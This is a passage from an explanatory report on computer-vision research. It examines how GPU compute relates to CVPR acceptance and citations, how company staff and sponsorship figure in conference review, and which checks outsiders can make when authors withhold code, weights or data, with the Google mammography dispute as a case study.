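The comparison with rejected papers is the most relevant evidence, but also the weakest. Of the eight conferences, only ICLR published its rejected and withdrawn papers, and the team found just over 600 of them on foundation models. On average, these had smaller teams and used fewer GPUs and slower hardware overall than accepted ICLR papers. But the two groups overlapped so much that Hao and colleagues call their distributions "very similar". If rejected papers reported GPU numbers as rarely as the whole sample did, the comparison rests on about 100 of them, enough to detect only a large difference.

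The paper's introduction makes the broader claim that GPU access is associated with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences. The data can't support this because seven of the conferences supplied no rejected papers for comparison.

Hao and colleagues also found that institutions with more GPUs had slightly more citations per paper. The relationship was clearer when they measured compute in trillions of operations per second, which accounts for newer GPUs being much faster. Some institutions with little compute still produced highly cited papers.

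Chen, Bao and colleagues examined citations more carefully in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (August 2026), using 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the model and the number of GPUs. For those papers, the researchers multiplied the number by the model's top speed, taking the largest setup mentioned. The median language paper in 2025 also used about four GPUs, measured as the equivalent of NVIDIA A100s.

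Computing power was far more concentrated than citations or awards. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the reported computing capacity, but received 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. Of these high-compute papers, 14.5% were in the most cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, adjusting for the conference, the size of the team and the number of institutions involved. Ten times as much computing capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 places on a citation ranking from 0 to 100. Adding compute to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in that ranking. On a ranking that compared papers across a broader field, the rise was 1.3 places and could have been due to chance.

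The association looked much larger when Chen and colleagues modelled raw citation counts instead of rankings. Ten times the computing capacity then went with 61% more citations. A few papers with thousands of citations strongly affect a model of raw counts, whereas in a ranking the most cited paper is only one place above the next. Compute may therefore matter more for producing the rare, very famous paper than for improving an ordinary one. The results for awards partly fit this, since ten times as many GPUs went with 1.7 times the odds of an award, but the link between awards and total computing capacity was too weak to rule out chance.

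### Why the results differ

Hao and Chen both find a modest link between compute and citations, so their studies disagree less than the titles suggest. The results for acceptance differ more, with compute correlating strongly with acceptance at CVPR but only weakly at ICLR.

Part of the reason may be that training on images and video often takes a lot of processing, while many language papers study a model that someone else has already trained. Nearly half of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample were about using trained models rather than training them. CVPR also asked all submitters what hardware they had used, including those whose papers it later rejected, so its sample was far larger and more complete than anyone could piece together from published papers.

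Chen and colleagues studied only accepted papers, so their results don't contradict CVPR's. Compute could strongly affect whether a paper is accepted but have little effect on how often it is cited afterwards. If reviewers judge a paper on the combined strength of its idea and its experiments, a paper with few experiments needs a better idea to be accepted than a paper with many. Accepted papers that used little compute would then have better ideas on average, and might be cited just as often as the others.

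The two published studies also classify company papers differently. Hao and colleagues classified each paper by its senior author's employer and found no significant difference in GPU use between academic and company papers. Chen and colleagues found that papers involving companies reported more powerful hardware, even after adjusting for topic and year. Under Hao's method, a professor's paper would count as academic even if its experiments ran on a company's computers, which could hide some of the company advantage.

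### Correlation and cause

Even a strong correlation between computing power and acceptance at CVPR would not show that GPUs get papers accepted. Groups with many GPUs tend to have more staff, more experience of writing for CVPR and colleagues who can criticise a draft before the deadline. The success of their earlier papers may also have helped them win the grants that paid for the GPUs. These groups might still do better than most with half the hardware.

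Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of the link between computing capacity and citations comes from advantages like these. For 2,077 papers, they had data on the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing record and how often other researchers cited work from the same institutions. Before any adjustment, ten times the computing capacity was associated with a rise of 3.1 places in the citation ranking of these papers. Adjusting for the authors' and institutions' records reduced the rise to 2.7, and also adjusting for whether the paper had public code or other artefacts reduced it to 2.65.

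Reputation and experience therefore seem to explain only about an eighth of the link, which is some evidence that compute is more than a stand-in for them. The evidence is mild because a publishing record doesn't show how well a group chooses its problems, or whether it has an engineer who keeps the cluster running. Chen and colleagues say their estimates should not be read as causal.

A better test would give some groups extra compute at random. A public programme with more good applicants than it has GPUs for could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many papers the winners and losers got into CVPR over the next two years. Following the same groups before and after they bought a new cluster would be easier, but any rise in accepted papers might be due to people they hired at the same time.

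### Public compute for universities

CVPR hoped that strong links between compute and acceptance would strengthen the case for government programmes that provide compute to groups with little of their own. Its guidelines mention the US National Science Foundation's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), programmes in the European Union, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD.

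The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, with government agencies and companies contributing computing time and other resources. The federal task force that designed it had proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Britain has put £225 million into Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs, which opened fully in 2025.

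Isambard-AI has enough GPUs to give four each to 1,362 projects at once. That would make a real difference to British vision groups if they didn't have to share the machine with researchers in many other fields. A national machine is perhaps most useful for the occasional project that needs hundreds of GPUs for a month, more than any single university group could justify buying.

Public compute could make the competition for acceptance fairer, but it would not necessarily get more papers accepted overall. If CVPR keeps accepting about a quarter of submissions, an extra acceptance for one group means one fewer for another, and reviewers may simply raise their standards if every group runs more experiments. Public compute would also let more outsiders check large-scale results, provided the authors had released the necessary code, weights and data.

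Researchers can also use less compute if someone else has already trained a suitable model. INSID3, a CVPR 2026 paper, uses Meta's vision model DINOv3 to pick out objects in photographs. According to *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, a user marks an object in one picture and the method finds it in others with no further training. INSID3 relied on access to the model's internals to find and remove a bias that confused an object's position with its identity, which would not have been possible through an interface that returned only finished answers.

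When research needs only a model's outputs, paid access to a company's model can replace a group's own GPUs. Chen and colleagues point out that papers based on this access may depend on a great deal of the company's compute while reporting no hardware. The researchers must pay for access, and they need the company to keep the model available.

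## Company staff, reviewing and sponsorship at conferences

Company researchers review papers and sit on conference committees, and companies pay for exhibition booths, receptions and name-tag lanyards. Whether this helps the companies' own papers depends mostly on who chooses the papers and whether those people know who wrote them.

### From submission to prize

CVPR uses double-blind review, which means authors don't know who is reviewing their paper and reviewers don't see who wrote it. According to CVPR's reviewer guidelines, area chairs don't see the authors' names either. The six program chairs see everything, but they could not submit papers in 2026.

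| Step at CVPR 2026 | Who decides | Do they see the authors' names? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | At least three reviewers per paper | No |
| Acceptance (4,089 papers) | Area chairs in groups of three, then the program chairs | Area chairs no, program chairs yes |
| Highlights (578) | Area chairs and the 41 senior area chairs | Area chairs no, senior area chairs not specified |
| Orals (141) | Program chairs, from area chairs' nominations | Yes |
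| Award candidates (74) | Program chairs, from area chairs' nominations | Yes |
| Winners | A seven-member award committee | Presumably |

Highlights are papers marked in the programme for their quality and potential impact. About one in seven accepted papers became a highlight and one in 29 became an oral. Fewer than one in 200 submissions became an award candidate.

An algorithm matches papers with reviewers and leaves out people with a known conflict of interest. Reviewers should also return a paper if they and one of its authors work at the same institution, have collaborated in roughly the past three years, or were ever student and adviser. A Google employee should therefore never review a Google paper, but could still review a paper from a rival company or one that builds on Google's methods.

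Anonymity is weaker in the selection of orals and awards than in acceptance. The program chairs know the authors' names when they decide on the orals and award candidates, and the award committee chooses among accepted papers, many of which are online with names attached. A preference for famous laboratories could therefore affect prizes more than acceptance. This is only a possibility, since nobody can rerun the 2026 awards with the names removed.

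### What reviewers do when they see the names

The most useful evidence comes from WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that had always shown reviewers the authors' names. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers into a single-blind group, which saw names and affiliations, and a double-blind group, which did not. Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each group.

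The team counted Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook as top companies, and 90 papers had an author from at least one of them. Among papers that the double-blind reviewers had rated equally highly, having such an author multiplied the odds of a positive single-blind review by 2.10. So if a paper without one had a 25% chance of a positive review, a top-company paper of the same apparent quality had a 41% chance. The confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.3 to 3.4, which puts the chance in this example between 30% and 53%. The multipliers for famous authors and top universities were smaller, at 1.63 and 1.58.

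Two of the three researchers worked at Google, which was among the apparent beneficiaries. They still recommended that WSDM strongly consider double-blind review.

The 2.10 figure may not be entirely due to bias. The study measured each paper's quality by averaging just two double-blind reviews, and reviewers often disagreed (the correlation between two double-blind reviewers of the same paper was 0.38). If top-company papers really were somewhat better on average, two noisy reviews would pick up only part of the difference. Another pair of reviewers would then tend to rate these papers higher than the first pair's scores predicted, even without seeing a name. A cleaner test would have compared how often reviewers who saw names and reviewers who didn't recommended the same 90 papers.

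Reviewers also bid for papers before the conference assigned them. Those who could see names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and leaned slightly towards top companies and universities. Some may have picked papers by authors whose earlier work they already liked. The single-blind group also read copies without names on them, and had to look at the reviewing website to see who the authors were. Tomkins and colleagues think this could have made the effect look smaller than it is.

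Other experiments had mixed results. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* compared single-blind and double-blind review on 530 conference submissions and found that single-blind reviewers favoured papers with more senior co-authors. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because reviews are noisy. Tomkins and colleagues summarise an older experiment at the *American Economic Review*, in which visible names made no significant difference to authors from top institutions, but authors from outside academia did better when their names were shown.

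Reviewers at CVPR don't officially see the names, so the WSDM figure is relevant there only to the extent that they find out anyway.

### Preprints and publicity

Reviewers can often find out who wrote a submission, because many authors post a preprint before or during review. CVPR does not treat posting a preprint as a breach of anonymity. It tells reviewers not to search for the authors, but a reviewer who already knows who they are may usually still review the paper if they feel able to be impartial. In 2014, PAMI-TC's members voted that a submission doesn't break the double-blind policy if people can identify its authors only with outside help such as a web search.

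A paper can also reveal its authors without a preprint. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers with 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Large company laboratories may be especially easy to recognise, since few groups could train a model on thousands of chips or on a private collection of driving video.

CVPR used to ban authors from posting about their submissions on social media, to limit publicity. In 2023, PAMI-TC's members voted to repeal the ban from CVPR 2024 onwards. According to PAMI-TC, authors may now post about a paper under review as long as they don't name the conference before the final decisions. The repeal covered only the earlier motions on social media, so a separate motion from 2015 still forbids authors to discuss a submission with the media before acceptance.

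The repeal makes a reviewer who follows every rule more likely to see a paper in their feed with the authors' names attached. This probably helps companies more than most universities, because company accounts have more followers. But companies did not propose the repeal, and all 22 people who put forward the motion gave university affiliations. Doctoral students looking for jobs also have good reasons to want their work noticed before a decision that may take months.

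Partial anonymity still helps. If one reviewer in three recognised a top-company paper and reacted as strongly as the WSDM estimate implies, the average chance of a positive review would rise from 25% to about 30%, compared with 41% if every reviewer recognised it. The proportion of CVPR reviewers who recognise the authors is unknown, so the 30% figure is only illustrative.

### Company staff among the organisers

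CVPR's 2026 programme lists 76 organising posts, excluding two event contractors. Fifteen of these posts (20%) are held by people who list a company affiliation, including two people who also list a university. Some people hold more than one post, and each post is counted separately.

Staff at Google or Google DeepMind hold three of the 15 posts held by company staff. People at firms such as Adobe, Dolby, Yahoo! and the self-driving company Motional hold the others, most of which involve workshops, coaching speakers or the compute forms. No program chair or general chair lists a company.

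For comparison, about 26% of authors at vision conferences in 2019 had a company affiliation, according to Kotseruba and colleagues. Company staff therefore seem, if anything, slightly under-represented among the organisers. The programme gives no affiliations for the area chairs and senior area chairs, who have much more influence than workshop chairs over which papers are accepted.

One of the seven award committee members works at Google DeepMind, which shared in the 2026 best paper award. That member would normally step aside when the committee discussed a colleague's paper, but the programme was published before the award was announced and does not record how the committee handled conflicts. The other six members all list universities and could have outvoted the DeepMind member. The overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but it is a reason to publish the committee's conflict rules.

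### Joint posts, internships and disclosure

A joint post at a university and a company can give a professor's students access to data and processors that the university could not afford, and it gives the company access to the students. Two of the CVPR organisers hold such posts at Google, one jointly with Boston University and the other with the University of Washington.

A doctoral student on an internship spends a few months at a company, usually works on a project with its researchers, and may publish the result with them. The student earns a salary, and the company can use the time to assess a possible recruit.

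These ties can last longer than the period the conflict rules cover. Someone who interned at Meta five years ago and now teaches at a university could review a Meta paper, provided none of its authors is a former adviser or recent collaborator. That seems reasonable, since excluding everyone who had ever worked for a large company would leave CVPR with far fewer experienced reviewers.

In 2016, PAMI-TC's members passed a motion requiring CVPR authors to declare competing financial interests, such as shares, paid consultancy or gifts, just before the reference list. Authors may leave out the statement if their affiliation or acknowledged funding already makes the interest clear. A Google employee would not need to add anything, but a professor who lists only a university would have to declare paid work advising a camera company.

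The motion does more to inform readers than to protect the selection of papers. CVPR tells authors to remove affiliations and acknowledgements from the version that reviewers see, and they would presumably have to remove any financial statement that revealed who they were. The motion also covers only authors, so a reviewer's shares in a company would fall under CVPR's general advice to avoid anything that others might perceive as a conflict. That advice relies on reviewers to report their own conflicts.

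### What sponsors and exhibitors get

ECCV's published sponsorship prices for its 2026 conference in Malmö ranged from €20,000 for the Silver level to €35,000 for Diamond, before tax. All sponsors got job postings, a mention in the conference chair's welcome address, and their logo on the website and signs. The two highest levels also included a private meeting room and the CVs of attendees looking for jobs.

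A furnished booth of nine square metres cost another €6,000, and start-ups could take a smaller space for €2,750. Companies with a booth could also put their logo on the lanyards for €22,000 or on the conference bags for €38,500, which was more than the price of the highest sponsorship level.

In 2021, when the conference was online, CVPR charged sponsors between $3,500 and $25,000. The two most expensive packages included a 30-minute session about the sponsor's products, and the top one also included CVs. More than 100 companies took part in the 2026 exhibition, according to CVPR, which lists its prices for that year in a separate prospectus for exhibitors.

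CVPR's *Exhibitor and Sponsor Information* for 2023 tells potential customers that companies exhibit mainly for recruiting and publicity. It also reports a survey in which 48% of attendees came from industry. For 2026, CVPR's *Exhibitor/Sponsor PR Professionals* offered to pass sponsors' and exhibitors' press releases to journalists at no extra charge. This may bring more attention to company papers, but only after the program chairs have accepted them.

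ECCV's list of sponsor benefits includes no role in choosing papers. At CVPR, an outside firm, Hall-Erickson, handles sponsorship, while the program chairs handle submissions. But this separation seems to rest more on practice than on an explicit rule. TC PAMI's list of approved motions includes none on sponsors' papers, and the conflicts of interest that CVPR lists for reviewers concern employers, collaborators, students and advisers.

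Sponsors used to be more closely linked to paper awards. CVPR's *Sponsorship Information* for 2015 offered companies that gave at least $10,000 the chance to sponsor a paper award and present it to the winners, with priority for larger donations. The page did not offer them a say in who won. Some conferences still sell links to awards. In 2026, CAIAC, which runs a Canadian AI conference, offered a named award to sponsors paying $10,000 a year for at least three years.

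Sponsorship may therefore give companies influence, but this has not been shown. Comparing sponsors' acceptance rates with those of other companies wouldn't settle the question, because CVPR sponsors such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA also have some of the largest research laboratories. Checking whether a company's acceptance rate changed when it started or stopped sponsoring would be more informative, but would require data on rejected papers.

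### Whether company money biases research

Company funding could also affect research before anyone submits a paper. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded university research partly to look responsible and to draw attention away from the dangers of smoking. They argue that researchers who depend on company grants will tend to choose questions the companies like, even if neither side intends it. They do not claim that technology companies are deliberately manipulating academics.

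Researchers looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77, or 52%, had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Including past jobs, internships and support during doctoral or postdoctoral work raised the figure to 84%. These percentages leave out the many professors who published too little information to determine their funding. As shares of all 267 professors, they fall to 29% and 47%.

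The broader figure also groups very different relationships together. Mohamed Abdalla, for example, would count as financially associated with the industry the paper criticises because he once interned at Google.

Abdalla and Abdalla were mainly worried about research on AI ethics. They found that 58% of professors in that field whose funding was known had received company grants or awards, but their tables give the same percentage for professors working on AI in general. Companies may simply have been funding AI researchers, some of whom also wrote about ethics.

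Academics who read early versions of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper replied that peer review would protect research from its funders. Abdalla and Abdalla answer that medicine also has peer review but still treats tobacco money as a problem. They have a point, because reviewers can find errors in a paper but can't easily see which projects its authors decided not to pursue. They also note that Google itself questioned a critical group's research because Oracle, a rival, was paying for it.

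The tobacco comparison is weaker on evidence of harm. Court cases exposed internal documents that showed what tobacco companies wanted from their grants. For technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla cite a Reuters report that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research, which is evidence of pressure on employees but not on professors with grants. They also count how many academics had financial ties to companies, but they don't test whether those academics reached different conclusions from their colleagues.

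Their proposed remedy is also narrower than the comparison suggests. They want researchers who study the social effects of technology to be financially independent of the companies, but find company funding more acceptable for research on technical problems. Most CVPR papers would probably count as technical, although a face recognition paper could belong in both categories if its sponsor sells the system to the police.

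## What can be checked when code, weights or data are withheld

The bird model described earlier names one of 200 species and is right for 90% of its test photographs. If its authors withhold one of the five artefacts, outsiders can make only some checks.

### What each artefact makes possible

With the weights, the evaluation code and the test data, anyone can run the model and check whether it reaches its reported score, such as 90%. This catches simple mistakes and some undeclared tricks. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, report seeing authors leave difficult examples out of a test. They also describe authors who barely mention in the paper that they combined several models or averaged a model's answers over altered copies of each image.

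The weights alone are enough to test a model on new images. For example, *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) collects released models for detecting breast cancer in X-rays. Its software sets up each model, runs it on a dataset the user chooses and calculates the usual medical scores. Paid access to a company's model permits the same kind of test, provided the images can be sent outside the institution that holds them.

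Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that someone who has only the weights can hardly find out how a model was trained or on which data. This matters because the training set may include some of the test photographs. Suppose it includes 5% of them, and the model gets all of those right because it has effectively memorised them. The model then needs only 89.5% on the rest to reach 90% overall, so the leak raises its score by about half a point. An outsider who has both the training and test photographs can find the leak without the code. An outsider who lacks the training data can collect new photographs and see whether the score falls, but it may fall because the new photographs are harder.

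With both the training code and the data, outsiders can retrain the model. Either one alone can help them separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Suppose the bird paper introduces a new network, trains it on ten million private photographs and scores 90%, while an older network trained on one million public photographs scores 85%. An outsider who has the training code can train the new network on the public photographs. If it then scores 86%, most of the gain came from the extra data. An outsider who has the private photographs instead can train the old network on them and see how close it gets to 90%.

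| Check | Weights | Evaluation code | Test data | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the reported score | Needed | Needed | Needed | – | – |
| Test the model on new images | Needed, or paid access | – | – | – | – |
| Retrain the model and see how much its score varies | – | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Look for test images in the training set | – | – | Needed | – | Needed |
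| Separate the effect of the method from that of the data | – | Needed | Needed | One of these two | One of these two |

Outsiders can also write their own version of either program, though a different score is then hard to interpret.

Keeping test data secret is sometimes useful. Some benchmarks store the correct answers on a third party's server so that authors can't train on them. But if only the authors hold the test data, nobody else can check their results. Public test data can also be poorly documented. In a bachelor's thesis, *Behind the Labels*, Scorția (2025) examined 45 datasets used in the most cited CVPR papers and found that their creators had left out 29.6% of the relevant details about how people labelled the images. Only ten datasets came with any measure of how reliable the labels were. A score of 90% is weaker evidence of a model's accuracy if the people labelling the images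 often disagreed.

Authors who can't release a model can still publish its output for every test image. Others can then recompute the score without running the model. Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to give reviewers these outputs, the evaluation code and the logs of the training runs. They timed five experienced reviewers, who needed about five minutes to check a short evaluation script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. Authors could forge the outputs, as Hicsonmez and colleagues admit, so this check is better at catching mistakes than fraud. It also doesn't show whether the model works on other images.

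### Gains that may be due to chance

Repeated training runs of the same method give slightly different scores. Suppose a paper reports 90.5% for a new method and 90.0% for an old one, from one run each, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57 points. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still come out at least half a point ahead about 19% of the time. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 0.25 points, and the new method would come out that far ahead by chance only about 2% of the time.

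The released weights don't show how much results vary between training runs. Someone who runs them repeatedly on the test photographs will normally get 90.5% each time. Tests on new photographs can show that this particular model is better than its rival, which may be all an ornithologist wants to know. But a researcher choosing a method to build on needs to know whether the method tends to produce better models, and only someone able to rerun the training can find out. The authors could rerun it themselves and report the spread, but according to Hicsonmez and colleagues, not all of them do.

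In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) allowed for this variation when they tested how often released code gives the published numbers. The team, mostly from Google, started with the papers that ICML 2026 singled out as spotlights. They drew 50 at random from those that had code and weren't purely theoretical, then dropped 14 because of missing artefacts, heavy compute or reliance on closed models. For the remaining 36, five people working independently of one another used the authors' code to try to obtain each reported measurement.

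Even for well-regarded papers with released code, only 70.3% of 1,463 measurements matched the paper. Another 12.5% ran but gave a different number, 12.7% failed because of missing files, software conflicts or faulty code, and 4.4% needed too much compute or access that was restricted.

The definition of a "match" was also fairly generous. The published number had to lie within about three standard deviations of the average of the five reruns, or within 1% of that average if this was wider. The bird model had a standard deviation of 0.4, so its published score could be 1.2 points from the average and still pass. That margin is reasonable for checking whether a score is roughly right, but it could be too wide to confirm a half-point lead over a rival. Some results varied far more than the bird model's. In about a third of the matching measurements, the highest and lowest reruns differed by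 more than 10% of the published score.

Poor packaging accounts for part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues also gave the 1,029 matching measurements to AI agents, which succeeded 76.4% of the time with the original code. The rate rose to 92.6% when another agent first repaired the code, fixed the software versions and wrote launch scripts and a guide.

### Replication without the authors' code

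Outsiders can often replicate a paper's claims without using its code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports one person's attempt to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. A paper counted as replicated if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway on exact numbers. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

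Raff's success in implementing a paper did not differ significantly by whether its authors had released code. Raff never used the code, so the finding means only that authors who share code don't write noticeably clearer papers. Raff succeeded more often with papers that stated their settings and with papers that needed fewer readings. The second finding is partly circular, because a paper that is hard to implement will get more readings.

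Help from authors was associated with a much larger difference in replication. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and replicated 22 of the 26 that got a reply, but only one of the 24 that did not. Raff replicated 68% of the remaining 205 papers, so the 50 were presumably harder cases. Authors who answer questions may also write better papers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap suggests that many papers leave out something essential that their authors could explain in an email.

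The 63.5% replication rate is probably too high for machine learning in general. Many of the papers described well-known algorithms that Raff wanted for a software library, some of which textbooks explained. Raff also left out any paper whose code Raff had seen before replicating it, which would exclude cases where Raff got stuck and then looked at the code. More important for company research, Raff never replicated a paper that needed a computing cluster, despite having access to one.

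In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) compared papers with and without code, using the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, using the authors' code where it existed and writing new code where it didn't. They did not contact the authors.

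They reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%), and of five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 3% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming. Researchers who shared code may also have been more careful in other ways.

One paper with code counted as reproduced even though the team had completed only one of its ten experiments. The single failure among the papers with code and data is more informative, because the team completed 24 of the paper's 31 experiments and none of the results agreed with the paper. Since it had the original code, the failure is hard to blame on the team's work. Five of the ten unsuccessful attempts without code produced no results, so they are not evidence for or against those papers.

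Incomplete or badly documented code was not much of an obstacle for Gundersen and colleagues, as long as they could read it. Unclear data was a bigger one. They failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one in the paper, or any of the four that did not explain how the data had been divided into training and test sets.

### How many vision papers allow these checks

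Hicsonmez and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI laboratory of Valeo, a car-parts company, counted what authors release at the main vision and machine learning conferences. They used software to extract the links from each paper and a language model to identify the likely code repository, which they then tried to download. They used the same language model to assess what the download contained.

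Of 2,871 papers at CVPR 2025, 44% had public code for training or testing, 39% had training code and 26% had weights. The shares were higher in 2022, at 48% for any code and 31% for weights. Outsiders could therefore recompute the scores of only about a quarter of the 2025 papers without first training a model, apart from papers whose methods need no trained weights of their own.

The language model identified 1,962 likely code links in CVPR 2025 papers, but 403 of them failed to download and another 292 contained neither training nor test code. Some of these failures were the language model's mistakes, such as links to tools that the paper only mentioned. The team adjusted the model's instructions until the results matched a human reading of 100 papers, but it reports no test on a fresh sample, so the error rate is uncertain. The researchers think they slightly overestimated how much authors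 release. Their figures don't separate company papers from university ones.

### The mammography dispute

The best-known argument about a closed result in image analysis concerns *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, which Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues, many of them at Google Health, published in *Nature* in January 2020. Their system looked for cancer in mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Compared with the original readings by doctors, it reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 points on British data.

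Google Health (2020) said in answers to common questions, published at the same time, that researchers could apply for access to the British images, but that it had used the American ones under a licence and they were not public. The team had also trained a version of the model on British data alone, and it still did better than the radiologists when tested on images from American women. Releasing the weights would have let other researchers run this kind of test on new images, but without them only Google and its partners could.

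The researchers did not release the paper's training code because, they said, it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". But they said their description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, a reply published in *Nature* in October 2020. They pointed out that the system combined three networks, but the original paper gave the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and the length of training for only one. It also left out the settings for the random changes made to the images during training. They argued that nobody could rebuild the system from the text without these details.

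They suggested that Google could publish its code with documentation, even if the code depended on internal systems and wouldn't run elsewhere. It could also release the weights, using established techniques to stop them from revealing patients' data. If the images had to stay private, it could release the system's predictions with the correct diagnoses, or let a few independent investigators examine the data. They wrote that the paper, as it stood, amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

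McKinney and six colleagues at Google answered in the same issue:

- On data, they said that the British images were available on application and that another group had already published results using them. The American images belonged to a hospital system, whose ethics board had approved sharing them with Google but not with the world.
- On code, they pointed out that most of the system built on programs that Google had already made public. The rest mainly moved data around and managed Google's computers, and was "of scant scientific value" to outsiders.
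- On weights, they warned that regulators might class the model as a medical device, that liability for mistakes was unsettled, and that attackers might extract information about patients from it. They added that medical technology had to remain a "sustainable venture".
- On the missing settings, they conceded the point and supplied the details in an addendum.

The privacy argument is strongest for the images, and Google could not publish data it didn't own. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold the training code, which need not contain any patient's data. The argument about internal systems explains why the code would be hard to run, but Haibe-Kains and colleagues had asked for it partly so that people could read it. The reply did not take up their suggestion to release predictions and diagnoses, which would at least have let others recompute the scores. Its line about a sustainable venture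 seems to be the closest it came to giving a commercial reason.

The addendum still helped, because it let a team with access to the British images attempt an independent replication with the correct settings, which the original paper had not made possible. But outsiders still could not test the actual model or repeat the American comparison, which had shown the larger improvement.

Google was not unusual in keeping its code private. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviewed 371 studies and found that only 65 (17.5%) reported sharing any of their code, and that count includes studies that offered it on request.

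The system's later results are mostly encouraging. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested an updated version on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. It detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers not found until up to 39 months later. The system wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the first reader.

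The team then ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using images from around 2016, and the equipment and the readers' habits had since changed. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Only a test on new images could have exposed this problem, because rerunning the original evaluation would have given the same good score.

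Google employees helped run this study too, alongside researchers from hospitals and universities. Before testing, the team replaced any women whose images it had already used to train or test the system. Outsiders could not have done this without the list of training images. The results support the general claim that the system can match specialists, but they don't confirm the exact figures from 2020 because the model and the patients were different.

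### Whether a clear description is enough

Some researchers think the emphasis on code is misplaced. Raff argues that a paper is scientifically complete only if a reader can reproduce its results without the authors' code. If only the original program gives the reported result, the paper has probably failed to explain what makes the method work. Readers can test that explanation by writing their own code, since rerunning the original only shows whether it still gives the same number.

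Gundersen and colleagues strongly favour releasing code but accept part of this argument. They point out that a program may not do what the paper describes, so people who run it without reading it may confirm a number that doesn't support the conclusion.

A reproducible result can still mislead. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's released code, cites earlier work in which researchers managed to reproduce 12 neural network methods for recommending products or films, all from prestigious conferences, and found that simple alternatives beat 11 of them. The published scores were genuine, but those 11 methods were no real advance. The researchers could make that comparison only after they got the methods working.

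Chris Drummond, a long-standing critic of compulsory code release, goes further. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, he argues that reproducibility is not essential to science, that requiring authors to submit code would reduce reviewing to narrow technical criteria, and that misconduct does little damage. The last point is hard to apply to a medical system that hospitals may adopt based on a paper.

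Written descriptions often leave gaps that the code could fill. Of the 22 papers whose results Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce, 12 described their implementation ambiguously, and page limits make this hard to avoid. A good description and public code therefore serve different purposes, and authors who provide one still have reason to provide the other.

AI is making it easier to recreate withheld code from a paper. *Paper2Code* (2025) describes a system that generates a program from a paper's text alone. People checked five of its programs by hand, after debugging some of them. Four at least partly reproduced the reported results, and the fifth failed because it measured the network's errors incorrectly during training. The sample is tiny, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

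The cost of training is the main obstacle to replicating the largest models, even when AI can write the code. Suppose one training run takes 1,000 GPUs for 30 days. That is 720,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Measuring a half-point gain properly, with five runs of the new method and five of the old, would cost over $14 million. A group that can afford only one run has to compare single scores, so it cannot tell whether a replication failed because the method doesn't work or because the run was unlucky. It could train a smaller version instead, but a method that helps at a small scale may not help at a large one, and vice versa.

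A few well-funded groups have rebuilt large company models, including OpenAI's CLIP, which links images with text. Most outsiders cannot afford to do this, so they could not test such a model's results even if they had a perfect description of it. With the weights, they could recompute its scores and try it on their own images, usually for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

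## How outside researchers rebuild unreleased results

When a company publishes a result but withholds the data, outsiders sometimes try to build an equivalent from public materials. This is harder than an ordinary replication because they have to find substitute data as well as write new code.

### The steps of a rebuild

Take the bird model again, with its 90% score and its ten million private photographs, and suppose that its authors released only the paper. An outside group would typically go through five steps:

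1. Infer the recipe. The group takes the network's design and settings from the paper, then guesses or tests whatever the paper leaves out. The unofficial D4RT code is still at about this stage.
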